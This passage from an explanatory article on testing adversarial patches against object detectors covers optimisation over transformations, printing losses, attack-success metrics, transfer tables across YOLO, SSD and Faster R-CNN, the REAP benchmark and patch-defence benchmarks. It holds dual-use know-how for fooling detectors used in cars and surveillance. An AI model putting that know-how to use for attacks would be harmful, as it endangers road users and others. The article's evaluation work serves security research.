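# Testing adversarial patches on object detectors across detectors, environments and camera angles

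## What an adversarial patch does and what a test has to measure

An adversarial patch is a bounded, printable pattern optimised to make a vision model fail on images that contain it. It may be a sticker on a stop sign, a print on a shirt or a decal on the roof of a truck. The attacker changes the scene but does not alter the camera or the software. Many patches target object detectors, which cars, drones and surveillance systems use to find objects in a full scene. A detector returns a box around each object it finds, with a class and a confidence score.

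It is easy to show an adversarial patch working in a single photograph, but its wider effect is hard to evaluate because a pattern that hides a car in one frame may do nothing from a few metres further back, in weaker light or on a different detector. Any claim about a patch's real-world effect therefore depends on how researchers tested it, and they differ a good deal in what they count as a success.

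### How a detector turns an image into boxes

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) used altered stop signs to attack YOLO v2, a detector whose output has a fixed shape. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. Each box has a position and size, a box confidence (the estimated probability that it holds any object) and a probability for each of 80 classes. The detector multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely class, and discards the box if the product falls below the confidence threshold. Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, so a final step called non-max suppression keeps the best one and removes the overlapping duplicates. Faster R-CNN, the other detector in many early tests, first proposes regions that may hold an object and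 then classifies each region.

A tester checks whether a surviving box is correct by comparing it with the true box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, which is a common pass mark.

An adversarial patch can cause three kinds of failure, which *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) calls hiding, altering and creating. A hiding attack, also called a disappearance attack, succeeds if the detector returns no box for the object. This is hard because the attack must suppress every one of the many possible boxes near the object, so Eykholt and colleagues minimised the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the output. An altering attack leaves a box in place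 but with the wrong class. A creating attack makes the detector return a confident box where there is no object.

The distinction between hiding an object and altering its label is less clear in practice. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) pasted a pattern onto a stop sign in video frames, and Faster R-CNN either missed the sign or labelled it a kite. A test that checks only for stop-sign boxes counts both outcomes as disappearances. Both are equally bad for a car that has to stop at the sign, but a collision-avoidance system could still brake for a pedestrian who is detected but mislabelled.

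### Optimising a patch for more than one view

Optimisation adjusts the pattern step by step to lower a loss, a number that is small when the detector fails in the desired way. If the procedure uses only one image, the result tends to work only on that image. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for classifiers, models that give one label to a whole image. Adapted to a detector, with the two usual penalties, the objective is

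$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L\big(f(t(x,\delta))\big)\big]+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(\delta)$$

Here δ is the pattern, x a scene, f the detector and L the loss. The function t places the pattern in the scene and then changes the view, for example by rotating, shrinking or darkening the patch or adding noise. Each t is a random draw from a set T that the attacker has chosen. 𝔼 is the average over those draws, which the optimiser estimates from a new small sample at each step. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

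The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because a distant camera loses such detail.

The choice of T matters because EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range, as Athalye and colleagues note. For their printed objects, they sampled every rotation and varied brightness between half and double, but they sampled camera distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. Later tests in reconstructed scenes found that EOT tends to widen the range of views from which a patch works, but using EOT is no substitute for testing the patch.

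The procedure also needs a model to optimise against. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one with complete access to the target model, including its parameters. A real attacker may not have that access, so tests distinguish between the model used for optimisation and the victim, the model on which the tester tries the patch. Transfer means success on a victim other than the model used for optimisation.

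### From image file to detector output

Several steps separate the finished patch file from the detector's output. Each step can weaken the pattern, or it can weaken the detector, which is just as awkward for the tester.

The printer alters the patch first, because it can reproduce only a limited range of colours, its gamut, and may shift even those. Studies that penalise unprintable colours typically define them with a generic list. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, instead printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and restricted the optimiser to the gamut they measured. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied from one 3D print to the next, so they included random colour errors among their transformations.

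The surface limits the patch's size and shape. A decal for a vehicle has to fit on one flat panel. No one could stick a patch on a real truck the way a digital composite can place it, running across the cab, the gap and the cargo bed. Creases and curves distort the pattern, and a glossy sheet may reflect the sun.

Light and background affect the detector even when there is no patch. Lu and colleagues filmed ordinary 20-inch stop signs while driving past. Faster R-CNN found the sign in 16 of 17 distant frames in one series with trees behind it, but in none of 19 in another with open sky behind it. If the detector misses an attacked sign in the second setting, that miss is not evidence that the attack works.

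The farther the camera is from a patch, the fewer pixels the patch occupies in the image. Shrestha and colleagues give the example of a pattern 256 pixels across, printed two metres wide, in an aerial image where one pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The patch spans about 36 pixels of the image, so about seven pixels of the original pattern merge into one along each side, and finer texture averages out before it reaches the detector. An oblique camera angle compresses the pattern further, and the edge of the frame can cut it off. Eykholt and colleagues put two bar-shaped stickers on a stop sign and found that the stickers worked especially poorly when part of the sign was outside the frame.

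The lens then adds blur and distortion, the sensor adds noise, and the camera or the software may compress and resize the image. Lu and colleagues imitated part of this loss by halving the resolution of attacked images and then scaling them back up. When the attack used small changes optimised on a single image, this raised the number of images in which Faster R-CNN found the sign from 0 to 10 out of 10. A much stronger pattern optimised over many views still worked, with detections rising only from 1 to 8 out of 110.

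Finally, a patch's measured success depends on the detector's confidence threshold. A patch that lowers a score from 95% to 60% succeeds against a detector set at 80% but fails against one set at 25%, so a higher threshold makes an attack look more effective. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at 10%, although they give its default as 25%, and the version of Faster R-CNN they used had a default of 80%. Scores from different architectures may also not be equivalent, so a comparison across detectors should state every threshold.

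Together, these steps cause the digital-to-physical gap, the difference between a patch's success when pasted into images and when printed and photographed. Lu and colleagues made three patterns that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when mapped into video. Two of them worked only occasionally when printed and attached to a real stop sign, while the third, which was far more extreme, worked better.

### The 2017 dispute over distance and angle

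By 2017 researchers were already arguing about how much protection these steps give. The year before, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had shown that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed roughly head-on with a phone. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a camera on a car keeps moving. They altered pictures of stop signs with three standard methods aimed at YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut detection from 65% for unaltered signs to 29%. At 1.5 metres it had almost no effect, with detection at 28% for unaltered signs and 27% for altered ones.

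They then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. In one run YOLO mislabelled an altered sign as a sports ball for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over successive frames would still recognise the sign.

The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack could only affect the remaining 28%. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence on angle came from one simple laboratory trial and that much of their method was directed at irrelevant parts of YOLO's output. More importantly, they had not optimised the patterns to work from different views. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, interpreted the same results as showing that the patterns "do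 clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University added that a more sophisticated attacker would design a pattern to work from several angles.

Within days, Athalye (2017) published that attack in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post on OpenAI's website. He granted part of the objection, since enlarging an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. He then optimised over random scales, rotations and shifts, and the new picture kept its wrong label under all of them. Athalye and colleagues later 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier return "rifle". In 100 photographs from many sides, the classifier returned "rifle" 82 times, another wrong label 16 times and "turtle" twice. For a baseball patterned to be classified as an espresso, it returned "espresso" 59 times, another wrong label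 31 times and "baseball" 10 times.

These results showed that a fixed pattern can still fool a classifier when the view changes, but none of the tests used a detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues made that distinction the main argument of their next paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on images and videos of stop signs that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had altered to fool a classifier. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Evtimov's group had cropped each image to the sign and resized the crop before classifying it, and Lu and colleagues argued that this removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its boxes are imprecise, so the pattern's position within the box varies.

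In October, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and a fourth colleague wrote that there was no evidence that a physical pattern could fool a detector. By December, the first three had produced such evidence, using patterns optimised over frames from 12 videos and printed at full size. With trees in the background, Faster R-CNN detected one version of their most extreme sign in 1 of 35 frames, compared with 29 of 35 for a smaller clean sign. A milder pattern failed, with the sign detected in 37 of 44 frames. Patterns confined to one region of the sign, as a patch is, worked only occasionally. In their analysis, the most important predictor of success was the detector, followed by whether the attack was digital or printed, and then by distance.

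Other groups soon reported physical attacks on detectors. *ShapeShifter* (2018) attacked Faster R-CNN with changes so large that a person would probably notice them. Eykholt and colleagues used small stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85.0% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The same kind of sticker hid the sign from Faster R-CNN in 58.9% of frames indoors and 18.9% outdoors. Lu and colleagues had expected movement to protect detectors in general, which these attacks disproved, but they were right that an attack's success from one position is weak evidence that it will work from another.

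### Counting failures

The percentages from Eykholt and colleagues are attack success rates (ASRs), meaning the share of tested images in which the attack achieves its aim. Studies differ both in what they count as a success and in which images they include in the total.

Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors (weaknesses that an attacker plants during training), counts a targeted disappearance as a success only if the detector misses every object of the chosen class in the image. For a targeted misclassification, one box with the attacker's class is enough. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) is stricter and counts an attack as failed if a predicted box overlaps the true one even slightly.

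The rate's denominator matters just as much. Eykholt and colleagues divided by all frames, including any in which YOLO would have missed an unaltered sign. The alternative is to count only attackable images, those in which the detector finds the object when no patch is present. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar target recognition, similarly divides by the inputs that the model classifies correctly without the attack. The 2025 metric for patches on pedestrians also excludes every image in which the detector finds no person without the patch. Excluding images can raise or lower the rate, because it removes detection failures that the patch did not cause but also shrinks the total.

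Many benchmarks report a fall in average precision (AP) instead. To calculate AP, the tester ranks all boxes by score and works down the list, calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far) after each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, and often over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP as its main measure for digital attacks, while *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) uses both AP and ASR.

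The pairing is sensible because AP summarises performance over many thresholds, whereas a deployed detector runs at one. AP also depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If a patch halved every score in a data set, AP computed over all boxes would stay the same, but most of the boxes might fall below the detector's threshold. Many confident false boxes would lower AP even if the detector still found every real object. The study of unmanned stores found mAP and average recall insufficient for its three kinds of attack and added a separate count for each.

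*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) separates the effect of the patch from the difficulty of the view, which neither ASR over all images nor AP with the patch attached does. It defines attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate with nothing attached, under the same viewing conditions. The A4 trial of July 2017 shows why the subtraction is useful. YOLO failed on 71% of the altered signs at half a metre and 73% at 1.5 metres, so by the raw rate the attack was slightly stronger at the longer distance. But YOLO also failed on 35% and 72% of the unaltered signs at those distances, so the gain fell from 36 points to 1. *AdvScene* reports results separately for different distances and angles, because an average over a whole scene can conceal where a patch works. The set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds is its operational envelope.

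Attack gain still includes any effect of covering the object, whatever the pattern. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could put a bag over a stop sign or knock it over with far less expertise. A test can account for the effect of covering with a control patch, an unoptimised object of the same size in the same position. Net attack success is the ASR with the patch minus the ASR with the control. Shrestha and colleagues attribute most of the raw success against detectors in their aerial tests to the mere presence of an object.

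In an invented example, a tester photographs 100 cars, and the detector finds 80 of them with nothing attached. Of those 80, it misses 8 when a blank sheet lies on the roof and 20 when a patch of the same size replaces the sheet. The ASR over attackable images is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The control rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, so net attack success is 15 percentage points. The second row of the table covers all 100 cars, assuming the 20 cars missed at the start stay missed throughout.

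| Images counted | Failures, nothing attached | Failures, blank sheet | Failures, patch | Attack gain | Net attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 attackable | 0% | 10% | 25% | 25 points | 15 points |
| All 100 | 20% | 28% | 40% | 20 points | 12 points |

The same experiment can therefore produce a headline figure of 40% or 12 points, and both are correct. The net figure also doesn't identify which cars the pattern hid, since the 8 lost under the sheet may not be among the 20 lost under the patch. Readers can convert one row's figure into another's only if the tester publishes the counts behind the percentages, ideally car by car.

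## Patches pasted into photographs and tested on many detectors

The cheapest test of a patch needs no printer and no camera. The tester takes photographs from a public dataset in which annotators have already drawn the true boxes, scales and rotates the patch file, and overwrites part of each photograph with it:

$$x' = t(m)\odot t(\delta) + (1-t(m))\odot x$$

Here x is the photograph, δ the patch, t the warp, and m a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The tester then runs a detector on x′ and compares its boxes with the true ones. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *MVPatch* with INRIA Person, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, using 614 images to optimise patches and 288 to test them.

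Once the altered images exist, testing another detector takes only computing time. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports results for 21 detectors. Every detector receives the same pixels, so the method is well suited to comparing how vulnerable detectors are over thousands of images. It cannot show whether a patch still works after printing, because the pattern has never been printed or photographed. It is also a poor test of oblique views, because pasting introduces larger errors at steep angles.

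### Reading a transfer table

Researchers usually report the results in a transfer table, with a row for each detector they optimised a patch against and a column for each victim, meaning a detector they tested the patches on. The diagonal cells show how well each patch works on the detector it was optimised against, and the rest show how well the patches transfer to other detectors.

The table below rearranges results from Zhou and colleagues, whose patches imitate an ordinary picture to make people less likely to notice them. Values are mAP in percent, so a lower value means a stronger attack. SSD, like YOLO, predicts its boxes in a single pass. The last two rows are control patches.

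| Optimised against | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv4 | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 32 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 52 | 63 | 63 | 56 |
| YOLOv3 | 51 | 55 | 42 | 53 | 57 | 61 | 61 | 51 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 60 | 70 | 5 | 71 | 62 | 75 | 67 | 60 |
| YOLOv4 | 45 | 52 | 15 | 28 | 46 | 45 | 57 | 47 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 49 | 68 | 47 | 73 | 30 | 71 | 66 | 61 |
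| All five together | 30 | 31 | 13 | 27 | 23 | 36 | 55 | 42 |
| Nothing (the ordinary picture) | 59 | 69 | 57 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 67 | 61 |
| Nothing (plain grey) | 68 | 76 | 81 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 72 | 62 |

Testing a patch only on the detector it was optimised against overstates the threat. The patch optimised against YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLOv3, cut that detector's mAP to 5%, compared with 81% for a plain grey patch. On six of the other seven detectors, the mAP was within three points of the mAP with an ordinary picture as the patch, so the optimisation had almost no effect on them.

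The other rows are less extreme, but the pattern holds on average. The five single-detector patches lowered scores on the detectors they were optimised on by an average of 45 points relative to the grey control. The same patches lowered scores by 19 points on YOLOv5, 9 on SSD and 7 on Faster R-CNN, which were not used in the optimisation. An attacker who does not know which detector a camera runs should expect drops closer to those on these three detectors.

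An attack can lower a detector's mAP by more than the figure on the diagonal. The patch optimised against YOLOv4 lowered YOLOv3's mAP slightly more than the patch optimised against YOLOv3 did, which suggests that the optimiser had not found the best pattern for YOLOv3.

The control rows matter because detectors react differently to an unoptimised object. The ordinary picture alone lowered YOLOv3-tiny's score by 24 points relative to plain grey, but lowered Faster R-CNN's by only one. Some papers try to allow for this by reporting relative falls, but the same fall in points is then a larger percentage for a detector that starts lower. A fall of 20 points is 50% for a detector that starts at 40 and 33% for one that starts at 60. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) divides each detector's fall in AP by its AP under unoptimised reference patterns, and under those patterns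 the smallest and largest models of a family differed by about 20 points.

Even a large set of test detectors may consist of closely related models. The 21 detectors in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches* are all versions of YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, so their average result is little guide to how the patches would perform against Faster R-CNN. Test detectors can also be outdated. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* uses older YOLO versions, SSD and Faster R-CNN because earlier papers did, and adds three newer detectors to make up for their age. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adequately explore the newest detectors.

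### Why a patch transfers to some detectors and not others

Detectors of the same family tend to share weaknesses. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, a patch optimised against YOLOv5 had an ASR of 87% on YOLOv2, but patches optimised against YOLO detectors had ASRs of only 4% to 30% on Faster R-CNN. In one scenario in *SwitchPatch* (2025), a pattern optimised against YOLOv3 had an ASR of 50% on YOLOv5 and 26% on EfficientDet, which has a different design. These rates can only be compared within each paper.

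Creating attacks follow a similar pattern. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a patch optimised to make YOLOv2 report a person where there is none. A higher AP for these false people means a stronger attack. The AP was 35% on YOLOv2, 23% on YOLOv3, 13% on YOLOv4, 11% on Faster R-CNN and 3% on SSD.

*AdvSerial* attributes the drop between families to differences in the detectors' output stages and training objectives. This is plausible because a pattern that suppresses the scores on YOLO's grid need not suppress the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes.

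Patches can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *AdvSerial*, patches optimised against D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had ASRs of 74% to 75% on YOLO, while YOLO patches had 16% to 62% on D-DETR. A tester who measures transfer in only one direction could therefore misjudge how similar two detectors are. Patches can also transfer between detectors with different architectures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

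Patches optimised for another task are weaker still. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) applied patches made for image classification to five detectors, and the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell only from 36.9% to 33.6%. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.9%. The paper presents this as transfer of the combined attack, but the comparison omits noise alone, so we can't tell from it how much the patch contributed.

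Even two detectors with the same architecture may respond differently. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) tested three published attacks on YOLOv2 in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors*, a benchmark from the French research institute IRT SystemX and the aerospace laboratory ONERA. They pasted each patch into the top-left corner of the image, where it touched no object of interest. This represents a poster on a wall that causes a detector to miss a pedestrian in the road.

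The most effective of the three attacks at this kind of remote hiding cut AP for people from 76.1% to 59.5%. It had almost no effect on a second YOLOv2 with different weights, where AP was 75.6%. The patch was also weaker in the opposite corner, where it reduced AP from 80.0% to 75.9%. The clean AP was different in that test because it needed a different selection of images.

Labarbarie and colleagues also calculated AP with and without the false boxes that the detector drew on the patch. For another attack, AP was 10.6% with those boxes included, but 74.4% once they were removed, less than two points below the clean score. The patch had caused false detections but left the people detectable. The confidence threshold was 0.0005, low enough to keep many boxes that a deployed detector would discard.

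Training data also matters, though its effect is hard to isolate when the detectors being compared differ in design. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) compared two versions of the same detector, Faster R-CNN. They trained both on the same dataset of road signs, but added adversarial patches to the training images of one. They then optimised new patches against each version. These made the ordinary version miss or mislabel 39% of the signs it had detected without a patch, compared with 5% for the patch-trained version. Patches optimised against an ordinary YOLOF, a single-pass detector, succeeded on 3% of the signs that the patch-trained Faster R-CNN had detected without a patch.

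Confidence thresholds also affect transfer rates, so when detectors are tested at different thresholds, differences in their attack success rates reflect both the detectors' weaknesses and their settings. Hingun and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best balance of precision and recall on clean images. Outsiders may not know the threshold or the training data of a detector in a commercial product.

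### Optimising against several detectors

An attacker can make a patch less dependent on one detector by optimising it against several. Zhou and colleagues tried this with five YOLO models, minimising either the average of their object confidence scores or only the highest score. Minimising the average worked much better, reducing the mean mAP across eight victim detectors to 32%, compared with just over 50% when minimising the highest score.

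The averaged patch is listed in the table above as "All five together". On the three detectors not used to optimise it, it lowered mAP below the grey control by 46 points for YOLOv5, 20 for Faster R-CNN and 17 for SSD. These drops are at least about twice the average for the single-detector patches. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because several of the single-detector patches were very weak. The patch optimised against YOLOv4 alone came within ten points of the averaged patch on all three detectors.

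Zhou and colleagues label their summary score "black box", a term for attacks made without access to the detector being attacked, but the score averages over all eight detectors, including the five used for optimisation. Compared with a plain grey patch, the combined patch cut mAP by an average of 56% over all eight detectors and 37% over the three new ones, and the 37% figure is the one that measures transfer.

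*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues optimised their patch, AdvAD, against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. They adjusted the weight of each detector's loss so that neither dominated, and blanked out random squares of the patch so that its effect did not depend on one small area. They optimised the patch on INRIA and tested it on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC, two general collections of photographs. The table gives mAP in percent on MS-COCO for their method with different combinations of detectors. It also includes AdvPatch, an older attack optimised against YOLOv5 only, and a white square as a control.

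| Optimised against | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (AdvPatch) | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9 | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2 | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (final AdvAD) | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Nothing (white square) | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |

SSD is the only tested detector that was not used to make the final patch. On SSD, mAP was 20 points lower with the patch than with the white square, and on PASCAL VOC the difference was 18 points. The patch therefore transferred to a new detector and new photographs. But on SSD with MS-COCO, it improved on AdvPatch, which used only one detector, by about five points. The paper's average of 28.3% for AdvAD combines this SSD result with two results on detectors to which the attackers had full access.

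Zhu and colleagues give one figure per cell with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of a few points in this table, and the rankings based on them, may be due to chance. For example, the patch optimised against YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5 at 33.1%, while a patch optimised without YOLOv5 brought it down to 28.2%. They also photographed printed patches and report "high attack success rates" in the physical world, but they illustrate this with example images and give no rates.

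Zhou and colleagues report attack success rates (ASR) from physical tests. Volunteers held patches to their chests at distances of one to four metres, and YOLOv2 searched the photographs for people at a threshold of 0.75. Across all distances and angles, the best patch had an ASR of 26.3%, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary picture, a net attack success of about 21 points. At one metre the ASR reached 72%. These figures don't measure transfer, because YOLOv2 was one of the detectors used to optimise the patches. In the angle tests, volunteers turned the patch back towards the camera as they turned away from it, so the results don't show how well the patch works when seen from the side.

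### REAP: matching the patch to the photograph

A patch pasted into a photograph with its original colours can look much brighter than anything else in the scene. REAP, the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues, corrects for this by using the road sign under the patch as a reference. A standard sign has a known shape and known colours, so its pose and the lighting can be worked out from how it looks in the photograph. The benchmark contains 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas, a dataset collected around the world.

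To find the pose, the software traces the outline of each sign and fits an ellipse or a polygon to it. It then marks four reference points, such as the corners of a rectangle or the ends of an ellipse's axes. It matches these to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign to compute a perspective transformation, which it then applies to the patch. A triangle has only three corners, so triangular signs get a simpler transformation that cannot reproduce perspective. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected errors by hand.

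For the lighting, REAP changes every pixel value of the patch by the same rule:

$$\delta_{\text{relit}}=\alpha\,\delta+\beta$$

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the photographed sign, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.4 on a sign at dusk, black in the patch file becomes 0.1 and white becomes 0.4, so the pattern loses most of its contrast.

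Hingun and colleagues checked the rendering against 44 pairs of real photographs, each pair showing a sign with and without a printed patch. The perspective transformation placed the patch's corners with about a third less error than shifting and scaling alone. The check compared positions and colours but not detections, so it does not show that a detector would miss a sign with the printed patch whenever it misses one with the rendered patch. Each patch's physical size is also approximate, because REAP assigns one standard American size to each type of sign.

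The REAP paper compares its benchmark with a simpler test of the kind common in earlier work. The simpler test takes one clean drawing of each sign, adds the patch, rotates the sign by up to 15 degrees and pastes it onto a street photograph. The version of REAP used in the comparison groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size, with one patch per class, and gives the attacker full access to the detector. The detectors are Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, which is transformer-based. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of the signs that the detector found without a patch, counting a wrong label as a success.

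| Patch size | Faster R-CNN, simple | Faster R-CNN, REAP | YOLOF, simple | YOLOF, REAP | DINO, simple | DINO, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73 | 39 | 89 | 39 | 57 | 28 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88 | 56 | 91 | 53 | 73 | 38 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 100 | 82 | 100 | 86 | 96 | 84 |

The simple test overestimated the attack's success in every case. In that test, the smallest patch was much more effective against YOLOF than against Faster R-CNN, but the two were equally vulnerable in REAP. The overestimate could be even larger for hardened detectors. Against the hardened YOLOF, the smallest patch had an ASR of 73% in the simple test and 13% in REAP.

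Hingun and colleagues conclude that the simple test does not predict REAP's results and that the two have no clear relationship. Their figures for individual sign classes support a weaker claim. With the smallest patch, the rank correlation between the two tests is roughly 0.85 for both Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, where 1 would mean that both tests put the classes in the same order. The simple test correctly showed that upside-down triangles and large diamonds are hard to attack, but it did not distinguish among the rest because so many had an ASR close to 100%. On YOLOF, eight classes had an ASR of at least 99.9% in the simple test but ranged from 12% to 89% in REAP.

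Ignoring lighting exaggerates a patch's effect more than simplifying its pose does. When the researchers switched off the lighting correction, the attacked YOLOF's mAP fell from 47.4% to 30.6%, and Faster R-CNN's from 53.2% to 39.3%. Replacing the perspective transformation with shifting and scaling lowered the two scores by only 1.4 and 3.3 points. Without lighting correction, much of a patch's apparent strength comes from contrast it would not have in a real scene.

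The paper's claim that patches are a smaller threat than previously believed depends on patch size. In the full benchmark, with 100 sign classes, the smallest patch raised the share of missed or mislabelled signs by 11 to 18 percentage points, depending on the detector. Two large patches raised it by 46 to 54 points, and Hingun and colleagues note that earlier successful attacks on stop signs used patches of about that size. These figures are attack gains, not net attack success, because the benchmark has no control patch.

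Better attacks might also do more damage. The researchers optimised each patch in the full benchmark on only five images. In the 11-class version, making a separate patch for every sign raised the ASR on the hardened Faster R-CNN from 5% to 16%. A real attacker could not do this, because it requires knowing the exact photograph in advance, but the result shows the standard attack was not the strongest possible.

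One result on hardening gives reason for caution about pasted images in general. In the full benchmark, the hardened DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of those with the smallest patch. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the detector had overfitted to the patches in its training images.

### A benchmark of defences, with a printed trial

The same caution applies to defences against patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, presented at ICCV 2025, re-evaluates 11 of them using 13 attacks, 11 detectors and two attack goals (hiding people and creating false ones). It uses four metrics: average precision (AP), attack success rate (ASR), processing time, and the overlap between the area a defence marks as a patch and the patch's true position. The dataset contains 94,000 images, made by pasting each of 94 patches into 1,000 photographs. Most of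 the defences try to locate the patch and blank it out before the detector produces its final output. Two offer mathematical guarantees, but only for a limited number and size of patches.

In the main test, every patch attacks the detector it was optimised against. This is a reasonable worst case for a defence, but it does not measure how well patches transfer to other detectors. Detectors with similar scores on clean images can perform very differently under attack. Faster R-CNN, YOLOv7 and the transformer-based DDETR all had a clean AP for people between 92% and 97%, but under the hiding attacks their average AP fell to 46%, 65% and 5% respectively.

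Across all 11 detectors, the hiding attacks cut AP from 92.7% to 30.7%. Three defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each restored it to about 76%, although PAD took about 30 seconds per image. How accurately a defence located the patch was a poor measure of how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located the patch most accurately, but attacks had the lowest ASR against NutNet.

The ranking also depended on the patches. Most defences made little difference against patches that resembled natural pictures, such as a dog, though these patches were weaker attacks even without a defence. Defences trained on a narrow set of patches did badly on new ones. One of them, SAC, left AP at 4% against an unfamiliar patch, but retraining it on the benchmark's more varied patches raised AP to 71%. Attackers who knew how a defence worked could often get around it, but PAD still worked well against them.

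The researchers also printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Without a defence, AP rose from 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. People are normally harder to detect from farther away, so the rise suggests that the patches became less effective with distance. They were also less effective in brighter light. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on.

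Many defences that had ranked below PAD in the digital test did better than it in this trial. PAD still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and blanked them out too. There was little sign of this problem in the digital test, where PAD reduced AP on clean photographs by only about one point. The paper still concludes that defences which do well on pasted patches generally work on printed ones too, as NAPGuard does.

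The printed trial is too small to establish a new ranking. It averages 18 frames per patch, but the distances and light levels alone make 15 combinations, without counting changes of angle. The trial does show that a defence can rank near the top on 94,000 images with pasted patches and still fail on printed ones, for a reason that those images did not reveal.

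## Simulated and reconstructed scenes

Pasting a patch into a photograph doesn't change the camera's position. Even REAP, which matches the patch to the pose and lighting of each sign, works on one photograph at a time. To measure how well a patch works as a car approaches it, a tester needs many images of the same scene in which only one condition changes. These are very hard to capture outdoors, so researchers use simulators, which render invented streets, or reconstructions, which are 3D models of real places built from photographs.

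### Why outdoor comparisons rarely line up

It is hard to test two camouflage patterns on a real car under identical conditions. By the time a team has photographed the first pattern from every side and replaced it with the second, the sun and shadows have moved, and the camera won't return to exactly the same positions. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) show comparison photographs in which the viewing angle and shadows differ between patterns. They reviewed over forty physical attacks and found that most of the papers had compared them under conditions that didn't match.

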